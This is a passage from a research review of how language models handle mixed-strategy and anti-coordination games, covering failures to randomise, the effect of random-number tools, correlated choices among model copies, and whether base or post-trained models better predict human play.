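Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each reply came from a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time decision and listed both players' prizes, without mentioning an equilibrium or suggesting that the model randomise.

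When the models reasoned, all six responded to their own prize. As Row with k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's human players had done the same. Multiplying all the prizes by ten had little effect, as it should, because it does not change the equilibrium. As Column with k = 8, the models varied more. Gemini never played Left, Nemotron played it 47% of the time, and Gemma 4 played it 15% of the time, the closest to the equilibrium rate of 12.5%.

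The resemblance to people makes the cause harder to identify, because a model could have learned to chase the larger prize from human writing before any post-training. Gemini's replies named Goeree or Holt in 13% of games at the $100 base prize, so its training data evidently included writing about the experiment. Foster tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints, so his results don't show which training stage produced the behaviour.

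### Reasoning that ends in a single move

The three models with public weights can also answer without reasoning, so Foster could compare the same network's play in both modes. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. As Row with k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top 65% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Nemotron went from 55% to 97%. Gemma 4 was already at 97% without reasoning, but with k = 4 it went from 56% to nearly 100%.

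Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found something similar in ordinary matching pennies. Without reasoning, their three larger models played heads and tails about equally often, mostly by alternating. With step-by-step reasoning, all three moved away from equal frequencies. Qwen2.5-72B's Nash distance rose from 0.06 to 0.59, on a scale where two players who never changed their moves would score 1.

Foster read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. In all 16 sampled replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly, then argued for one move. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. In the sampled replies where Haiku played Column, it generally justified Right by that move's higher equilibrium probability, while it chose Left by using the two players' joint earnings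 to break the tie. Haiku's nearly correct frequencies may therefore have come from switching between two arguments rather than from trying to randomise.

Picking one move in this way is not a mistake in a single round. At equilibrium both moves earn the same on average, so a player who knows that the opponent will mix correctly loses nothing by choosing either. The player does lose when the same argument leads to the same move in reply after reply and the opponent knows it.

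Some of the arguments were also inconsistent across roles. As Row, Gemini usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would be drawn to the large prize, and so always played Right. Row would do better with Bottom against a Column player who reasoned that way.

### Carrying out a stated mixture

A model can fail in these games because it chooses the wrong mixture of moves or because it cannot carry out the right one. To test the second possibility alone, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model how often to choose each of two letters. Foster used nine target probabilities for one of the letters, from 1% to 99%.

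With reasoning, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time the two probabilities differed. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840. A player that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the two were equally likely, would miss the nine targets by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

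Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points without reasoning and 18.4 points with it. Many of the reasoned replies seemed to describe an imaginary draw. 65% of Gemma 4's replies and 82% of Nemotron's contained phrases reporting a result, such as the number a die had landed on. But when the odds were unequal, Gemma 4's imaginary draws always produced the likelier letter.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same behaviour in eight earlier models. They asked for a "1" with a given probability and a "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. When the target for "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the highest setting available, made no real difference. A one-point change in the target could override even a strong preference for one word. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time when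 the target was 50–50 and "sun" came first, but it never chose "sun" when the target for that word was 49%.

In more complicated tasks, models did not always pick the most likely option. When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "0" 50% of the time, "1" 40% and "2" 10%, some never answered "0" and others always did. In a version of matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nearly always made the move with the higher equilibrium probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed no simple rule, and their choices did not match the equilibrium either.

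Yang and Zhang also presented a similar game as a story about a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product. The start-up would earn $10 million from the luxury product or $15 million from the affordable one, but only if a hostile incumbent chose the other product. The models rarely looked for an equilibrium here. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury because it reasoned that the incumbent would expect it to pursue the $15 million and would block that option. An incumbent who could predict that reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the start-up with nothing.

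Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers (RLVR) caused these failures, but they did not test this. Existing comparisons of checkpoints offer little support for this idea. In OLMo-2, SFT and DPO each added more sampling error than RLVR, and in West and Potts's games the final Tülu stage changed the scores less than DPO did. But many later reasoning models received far more RLVR, so it could matter more for them.

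### Seeing earlier choices

A record of past choices could help a model keep to a target over time. In one version of his task, Foster had the models make ten choices each, with their earlier choices in view. With a 50–50 target, this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55% overall, but only by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. With a target of one third, 44 of its 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times, whereas random choices would produce about 12 such sequences.

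Yang and Zhang saw the same correction within single replies. When they asked for two draws at once, the first was almost always the more likely answer, and the second often compensated for it. With a target of 48 or 49% for "1", for example, models tended to write "0" and then "1". Even in replies with ten draws, the last one was far from random. In a repeated game, an opponent could predict such a player's next move from its last move alone.

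### What a random-number tool repairs

In another version of both tasks, Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to call it and how to use the result. In the stated-probability task, they called it in nearly every decision, usually choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce, so all six could carry out a given mixture when they had the tool.

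The game also required the models to choose the mixture. The next table gives the percentage of replies choosing Top or Left when k = 8, first without the tool and then with it. The last column gives the estimated amount an opponent could gain by learning the model's habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

| Model | Top as Row | Left as Column | Opponent's gain |
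|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0, 55.0 | 16.7, 10.6 | 25.8, −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5, 58.3 | 23.1, 15.6 | 23.6, 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4, 73.7 | 1.6, 8.5 | 21.5, 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9, 78.1 | 0.0, 0.3 | 15.9, 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7, 99.0 | 14.7, 9.0 | 24.1, 11.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9, 52.8 | 46.9, 30.6 | 56.2, 13.7 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |

Four models remained clearly exploitable. For Haiku and Luna, an opponent's estimated gain was indistinguishable from zero, but the samples were too small to show that these models could not be exploited. An opponent who knew their exact probabilities might still gain as much as 14% against Haiku or 18% against Luna.

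Gemma 4 and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma 4 called the tool in 98% of decisions when k = 2, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8 and the large prize gave it a reason to prefer one move. Nemotron called it in 94% of those decisions but used the wrong probabilities as Column, playing Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

Nemotron's error as Column was especially costly because it gave Row more chances at the largest prize. With a base prize of $10 and k = 8, Row earns $18.75 on average at equilibrium. A Row player who always chose Top against Nemotron would earn about $31.40, or 68% more. Gemini also erred as Column by almost never choosing Left, but a Row player who always chose Bottom against it would earn only about $20, or 6.5% more than at equilibrium.

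The tool also more than halved the gain from exploiting Gemma 4, although the model's overall frequencies moved slightly further from equilibrium. Most of the improvement came when k = 2. Without the tool, Gemma 4 reached the correct 50% as Row only because its choices changed with the listing order, whereas with the tool it mixed within each version of the prompt.

When someone knows the right mixture in advance, Foster recommends telling it to the model and providing a random-number tool, which would avoid both problems. Otherwise, the model still has to recognise that it should randomise and calculate the probabilities correctly.

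### Deciding when to randomise

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models choose to randomise when given random moves. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races one unused horse in each of seven rounds. The faster horse earns a point, equal horses split it, and the player with more points wins. Before every round, the program suggested one of the model's remaining horses at random.

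A player who always races seven horses in the same order will lose to anyone who knows that order. The opponent can race its slowest horse against the player's fastest and a horse one rank faster against each of the others, winning six rounds to one. If the opponent chooses its order at random, however, all 5,040 possible pairings are equally likely whatever the player does. The player then does equally well on average with any order, so random play by both sides is an equilibrium.

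Yang ran ten tournaments between each pair of five models and compared each model's moves with the random suggestions. Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the suggestions, regardless of the prompt. Doubao kept racing its fastest horses early. When told that random play was the equilibrium, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often followed the suggestions against one another. When given the story of Tian Ji instead, a Chinese general famous for winning horse races by cleverly matching his horses against his opponent's, even these three models sometimes used fixed plans.

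The comparisons between individual models are rough because each pair played only ten tournaments. The clearest evidence of randomising also came from prompts that contained the answer, so it is better evidence that stronger models can follow strategic advice than that they can discover the strategy themselves. Against the weaker models, the stronger ones stopped following the suggestions and exploited their opponents' habits, which wins more often than equilibrium play, so not every departure from randomness was an error.

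### The same habits in people and models

People are also poor randomisers, so a fair standard for models should include human play. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six post-trained models the instructions from an earlier human experiment on rock-paper-scissors. A win with rock gave the winner 4 points and the loser 0, any other win gave them 3 and 1, and a tie gave each player 2. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

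People and models both chose the three moves about equally often. With these payoffs, an opponent who always played rock could exploit this, averaging 2.33 points per round to the player's 1.67. But players knew from the instructions only that wins earned more points than ties and ties more than losses, so they had to learn the exact amounts from the results. Their failure to find the equilibrium may therefore reflect slow learning as well as poor strategy.

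Zheng and colleagues found that players' next moves depended on the last result to a statistically significant degree for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. The gap between 40% and 50% could easily be chance, but people reacted to losses in various ways, while many models had one dominant response. They switched to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last move. For example, a model that lost with rock to paper would then play scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of their losses.

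This habit works only against an opponent who tends to repeat a winning move. Zheng and colleagues tested it against two programmed opponents over 50 rounds. The first usually repeated a winning move, and the models beat it by an average of 4.5 rounds. The second usually switched to the move it had just beaten. After winning with paper, for example, it would usually play rock, which beats the scissors that the model was likely to play. The models lost to this program by an average of 6.4 rounds and hardly changed their behaviour. People beat the first program by 2.0 rounds and the second by 6.4.

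Reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 lost to the second program by 20 rounds, the worst result of the six, while Claude 3.7, which also reasoned before moving, finished slightly ahead. Each figure comes from only three matches. Both programs were predictable, so the best play was to learn their rules, and no model needed better random numbers to win. The models that lost did so because they failed to notice a pattern that human players had exploited.

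### Strong play without mixing

Current models have difficulty with mixing, but they are not weak at strategy in general. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 50 new two-player betting games with hidden cards, similar to poker. Twelve post-trained models played more than 40,000 matches. On 27 games for which the researchers could calculate an exact equilibrium, the strongest models earned the full equilibrium value, while weaker ones earned less.

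As in matching pennies, a player can earn that value without mixing if the opponent keeps to an equilibrium strategy. Predictability also carried little penalty in the matches between models, because each match lasted a single deal and neither model had information about its opponent's identity or earlier deals. Models earned about 0.7 chips more per game when they were given the strategy of a programmed opponent.

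Gemma 4 31B finished in the middle of this tournament, even though Foster found that an opponent who knew its habits could gain 24% in matching pennies. More thinking time was associated with higher scores in all four model families that Shadarevian and colleagues tested, but the association was statistically significant in only one. Reasoning may therefore help a model avoid bad moves in a complicated game but still lead it to the same good move every time.

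## Groups of similar models that need to act differently

A predictable player in matching pennies does badly only if the opponent exploits that predictability. In anti-coordination games, which reward players for making different choices, players who think alike harm one another without meaning to. For example, if drivers all choose the same road because they expect it to be empty, they will fill it.

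### The minority game

In the minority game, an odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time, and the side with fewer players wins. Each winner gets 1 point and each loser −1. If eleven players all follow the same fixed rule, such as choosing the side that won the last round, they all choose the same side and lose, however clever the rule is. The best possible result is a 5–6 split, in which players lose an average of 0.09 points. If every player flips a fair coin, the splits are often less even and the average loss is about 0.25 points.

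The game is a simplified version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Arthur's simulated customers used a variety of rules to predict attendance. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, explain that this variety kept attendance from getting stuck in wasteful cycles.

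### When a stronger model loses its edge

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked how much a stronger model is worth when competitors use it too. They assume that weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + e, so e measures how exploitable they are. Each stronger agent reads this lean and chooses the other side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the population, and a vote for the weaker agents' favoured side counts as 1 and a vote against it as −1, the average vote is

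2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

As long as this is positive, the favoured side has the majority and the stronger agents tend to win. It reaches zero at the threshold share

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a very large population, when stronger agents make up less than this share, they earn 0.6 points per round on average and weaker agents lose 0.2. Above this share, if the stronger agents keep following the same rule, they lose 0.6 and the weaker agents gain 0.2. Greater reliability lowers the threshold, which would be one sixth with q = 1.

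The stronger agents could avoid the reversal by dividing themselves between the two sides. If they made up half the population, the best division would leave them 0.4 points per round ahead of the weaker agents. They could come close to that division without communicating if each chose by coin flip a little over two thirds of the time. The necessary rate rises with their share of the population, so a fixed rate would only move the share at which the reversal begins. Flipping a coin half the time, for example, would raise that share from 0.25 to 0.4.

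Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with eleven agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record. The researchers ran each setting one to three times and scored the last 50 of 100 rounds. The table shows the Pro agents' average payoff minus the Flash-Lite agents', alongside three predictions.

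| Pro agents (share) | Measured | Predicted: all oppose the crowd | Predicted: shared rule ignores the crowd | Predicted: best division | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.09) | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 (0.18) | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 (0.27) | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 (0.55) | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

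The single Pro agent's edge of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be chance. With six Pro agents, the edge had clearly reversed. Eleven Pro agents playing together lost 0.40 points each per round, while eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26, about as much as coin-flippers. The edge disappeared at a share of about 0.13. This is close to the 0.14 predicted by the formula using the pilot estimates of e and q, but the prediction has an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.25.

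The reversal does not prove that the Pro agents were predicting the crowd's lean. As a control, Chong and colleagues calculated what would happen if the Pro agents shared a rule unrelated to that lean. The predicted loss with six agents is almost the same, because six out of eleven are a majority whichever side they choose. The two explanations differ most for a single Pro agent, where the data are very noisy. Pro agents chose against the crowd's lean 54% of the time, compared with an expected 60% if they were predicting it and 50% if they were not. The Flash-Lite agents barely leaned, with an estimated e of 0.04, so the Pro agents had little lean to predict.

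In another condition, each agent received a private random number that it could use or ignore. This nearly eliminated the correlation between the Pro agents' moves when there were two of them, reduced it when there were six, and hardly changed it when there were three. The numbers did not restore the Pro agents' advantage, and the smaller loss with six comes from a single run. Only about one in six of the Pro agents' choices seems to have followed the number. Foster's models used random numbers well when their instructions stated the probabilities, but these agents had to work out when and how often to randomise.

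### Copies that choose the same answer

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-player version of the problem on 16 post-trained models and 301 people. Across twelve categories, players named any example of the category, such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some players had no reason to match or differ, some were rewarded only for matching another player's answer, and some only for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

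| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Rewarding the models for differing did make them match less often, but some of the drop from 58% came from an instruction to think thoroughly, which the unrewarded prompt lacked. Adding that instruction to the unrewarded prompt lowered the match rate to 45%. Models also varied widely. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time.

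In this condition, the models mostly reasoned about choosing something obscure, but two copies that search for an obscure answer in the same way may find the same one. The models were able to produce many other answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also reduced matches, although even at the highest settings the models matched more often than people did. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy lowered the match rate by only two percentage points.

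*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that when identical agents with identical information need to act differently, they cannot reach the best payoff without either randomness or some difference between them that they can use. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each played against a copy of themselves and were told this in the prompt. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result, through 0 for equilibrium, to 1 for the best. When the copies had to act differently, three Gemma models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. In the simplest game of this kind, two copies that draw independently from the same distribution cannot beat the equilibrium on average, so Luna's copies probably used a difference between their prompts, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2.

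*Theory of Scene* (2026) develops this idea into a method in which agents work out who does what from the situation. Predicting the other agent does not help if it is a copy, because an agent that can't decide between two equally good targets will predict the same indecision in its copy.

Similarity helps when players have to match. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model matched more than twice as often as people when matching was rewarded. Gemma 3 12B was one of the three Gemma models that did badly when copies had to differ, but it scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two of Sinishaw and colleagues' games that reward joint cooperation. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers were less diverse. People still did clearly better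 than the models on one set of questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

### Crowded bars and roads

In a repeated game, players can learn from earlier crowding, but they may all react to it in the same way. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four models decide in each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Groups of larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. The researchers compared this with players who choose at random, each using the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by group size. Such players would exceed the capacity in 26% of rounds when three share room for one, and in 31% when four share room for two.

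This benchmark sets average attendance equal to capacity, but the prompt told the models to maximise their own points. With three players and room for one, going wins if neither of the others goes, and staying away wins if both do. Players are therefore indifferent between the two when everyone goes half the time, and attendance then exceeds capacity in 50% of rounds. With four players and room for two, the equivalent figure at equilibrium is about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to these equilibrium rates, and only the larger ones exceeded capacity more often than self-interested players choosing at random would. The comparison between larger and smaller models is uncertain because their runs also differed in other ways.

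In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), twenty agents that could talk to one another kept attendance slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson's summary.

Crowding can get worse when agents see more of each other's past moves. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B play six games and varied how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. In the El Farol game, the group's total payoff tended to fall as the copies saw more. In the games that rewarded agreement, the total rose or stayed about the same.

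Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on the road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents took the road the message had not named, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who left the crowded road would have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26. The agents rarely switched, even after 100 rounds.

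Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes per trip. Some people usually followed the warning and others usually went against it, so stable differences between them may have split them between the roads, as random choices could have. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged 80.

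The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning reduced the crowding in GPT-5.4 mini. But GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

### Correlated trading

Traders who make independent mistakes partly cancel one another out, while traders who share a mistake can move the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven post-trained models 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and fair value could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. If the remainders of N traders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

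(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. The variance for one model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging over any number of such models would remove at most about half the variance.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. These findings are less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

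Correlation did not always harm the simulated market. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to fair value as models replaced random traders. The researchers then gave every model commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of models, pricing errors grew to five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Here the shared error came from the prompt, so it would have affected any models that believed the commentary.

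Evidence from other trading studies is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately for live trading calls still tended to agree and shared a bias towards optimism.

Using several model families does not guarantee varied trading either. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three families. When they added explanatory text to a layoff announcement, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

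### Possible causes of the correlation

Shared weights account for much of the matching between copies of a model. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairing different models instead of copies reduced matches from 27% to 8% when differing was rewarded. Prompts also affect matching. Ezaki and colleagues' agents had the same weights throughout, but adding one sentence to the prompt changed a nearly even split into most agents choosing the same option. Giving copies different personas made Ballestero and colleagues' results closer to those of people, though people were still better at differing.

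With no reward for matching or differing, different models gave the same answer 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people given the same task. Neither shared weights nor a shared prompt explains the models' higher rate of agreement. Overlapping pretraining data or similar post-training could be responsible. Ross and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible cause of the correlation in trading but did not test it.

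*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. The two models' preferences among 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three unrelated models. This suggests that post-training matters more than the base model, but Hermes gave usable answers only 37% of the time, and such noisy data would weaken any correlation. For written text, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT brings out a similarity already present in base models and that DPO and RLVR add little.

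Of the game and trading experiments described here, only *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes base models. The researchers took checkpoints from seven model families and had copies of the same checkpoint play one another. In one game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but each volunteer pays a cost. When the copies could see up to 40 past rounds, most of the drop in volunteering came with SFT: the rate fell from about 76% in base models to 47% after SFT, and then to 40% after a further stage, which was usually preference-based.

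These rates don't show whether copies made the same choice in the same round. If half of a group volunteers in every round, its rate is 50% and everyone always benefits. If the whole group volunteers in every other round, the rate is also 50%, but nobody benefits in the rounds when no one volunteers.

Researchers could measure the effect of preference-based fine-tuning directly by running Ballestero and colleagues' naming task on checkpoints from just before and just after that stage. The chance that two copies match is the collision probability, so they could estimate it by sampling repeated answers from each checkpoint.

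## Predicting what human players will do

A model can be good at predicting people but bad at playing against them, or the reverse, because people often depart from equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, the row player should choose Top half the time at equilibrium. When matching on Top paid four times as much as matching on Bottom, people chose Top 96% of the time. A model that predicted the equilibrium rate of 50% would have been 46 percentage points too low. Forecasts also don't need to vary, so a model that is easy to beat because its play lacks variety may still predict well.

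### Predictions from 120 pairs of models

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They tested the pairs on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four families of games:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that usually loses value with each round. The other player accepts or rejects.
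- In negotiation (1,182 decisions), a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item. A player can accept, reject or leave to trade with someone else.
- In persuasion (3,180 decisions), a seller who profits from every sale describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to buy it.
- In the repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions), people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal pays but mutual cooperation is better for both, or the Battle of the Sexes, where players want to match but prefer different options.

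For each decision, the prompt contained the rules and the game so far, and stopped just before the decision. The researchers took the model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to sum to one. They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The model with the higher correlation was counted as the better predictor. In bargaining, the correlation was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.03 for the post-trained version.

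Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation well below 1 with individual decisions, because those decisions are partly unpredictable. If people accept half of all offers with a probability of 60% and the other half with a probability of 40%, a forecaster who knows the probability for each offer would achieve a correlation of only 0.2 with the actual decisions.

A pair of models counted in a family of games only if both models assigned, on average, at least 80% of their probability to the possible answers and at least one model's correlation reached 0.3. Base models did better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that met these conditions. The table also shows the settings in which post-trained models did better.

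| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, round one only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, round one only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, round one only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received their usual chat format. The base models' lead fell from 9.7:1 to 5.0:1 when both received plain text, and to 5.3:1 when both received the chat format. The format may explain part of the lead but not most of it. Base models also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that told the model to predict a participant's decision and one that told it to be selfish.

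### Where post-trained models predict better

The one-shot test used 2,416 games in which each player chose once between two moves. The lottery test used 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Here the researchers could compare a model's prediction with the share of people who chose each option.

People's choices in the one-shot games correlated fairly closely with equilibrium, at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. A shift towards equilibrium would therefore have helped the models predict people's choices in these games.

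These reversals count against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's ability to predict. Li and colleagues did find such a broad loss for text. RLHF models predicted the next token less well than their base models, even in chat data, and further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. But if a general loss explained the game results too, post-trained models should also have done worse on one-shot games and lotteries.

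The pattern could still reflect a narrower loss of ability, if post-training makes a model worse at using a long record of earlier moves. That would matter in round five of a negotiation but not in round one or in a lottery. Shapira and colleagues found that base models took the lead from round two onwards, by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. This result fits a problem with long records and a change in the behaviour the model predicts equally well.

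Some of the reversals are also less certain than they appear from the totals. In round one, only the bargaining lead is too large to attribute to chance. The lottery result does not hold for Qwen, the model family with the most pairs. According to the correlations in the paper's appendix, the Qwen base model did better in 19 of the 26 lottery comparisons that passed the filter and had a clear winner.

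For the one-shot games, the appendix contradicts the main text. It lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, so no pair would reach the 0.3 that the filter requires, yet the main text reports 71 valid pairs. If the listed figures are correct, neither type of model could predict play in these games, and the score of 57 to 14 would be weak evidence that one type predicts better than the other.

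### Endorsed and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. Raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so training on their judgements would teach a model what people endorse. Real players also bluff, hold grudges and punish opponents who have treated them badly. This behaviour depends on earlier moves, so the two kinds of model should differ most after several rounds. In a textbook game played only once, people have less to react to and stay closer to the standard solution.

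This explanation combines two standards that can conflict: equilibrium play and behaviour that raters approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but most raters would probably approve of cooperation. The correlations of 0.41 and 0.28 show that post-trained models are closer to the equilibrium, which is what a textbook recommends to a selfish player, but not that the models expect people to be fairer or kinder. The study did not directly measure which moves raters approve of.

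Evidence from models' own play is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found that post-training made models volunteer less in the Volunteer's Dilemma, although one might expect models to volunteer more after learning to do what raters approve of.

### Limits of the comparison

The study doesn't show that preference-based fine-tuning causes the effect, because most of the post-trained models had gone through both SFT and a preference stage, and some had gone through only SFT. For example, Liu and colleagues list DeepSeekMath-7B Instruct, which is in one of the 120 pairs, as an SFT checkpoint. Mistral-7B-v0.3 apparently had no preference stage either, yet its correlation in bargaining fell from 0.43 to 0.09, so a preference stage may not be necessary for a large loss.

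The filters dropped 245 of the 480 possible comparisons. Without the filters, base models still won by 380 to 100, but the ratio was 3.8 to 1 instead of 9.7 to 1. In persuasion, the correlation filter changed base models' lead from 35–17 to 32–4, so it removed mostly wins for post-trained models. It is reasonable to ignore pairs in which neither model predicts well, but the ratio depends heavily on the cutoff.

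The 120 pairs are not independent. Thirty-two are pairs of Qwen models, and some pairs share a base model or a post-trained one. The paper's calculation of the very small probabilities of a chance result treats each comparison as separate evidence. The consistency across model families is more convincing, since base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

All the human players faced language models. Those in the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games did not know this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible. Two people playing each other might produce different histories, such as longer feuds, and the study doesn't show whether base or fine-tuned models would predict those better. It also excludes closed models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Among the open models, the advantage of base models grew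 with size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

The most serious limitation of Shapira and colleagues' comparison may be that it used token probabilities for both base and post-trained models. Their results therefore show which type of model has a next-token distribution closer to human play. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on surveys and psychology experiments, and found that post-trained models did much better when asked to write down percentages than when researchers read their token probabilities. With token probabilities, many post-trained models did worse than a guess that all options were equally likely, while base models did reasonably well. A post-trained model might therefore still give a good estimate if asked what percentage of people would accept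 an offer.

### Lost diversity or different expectations

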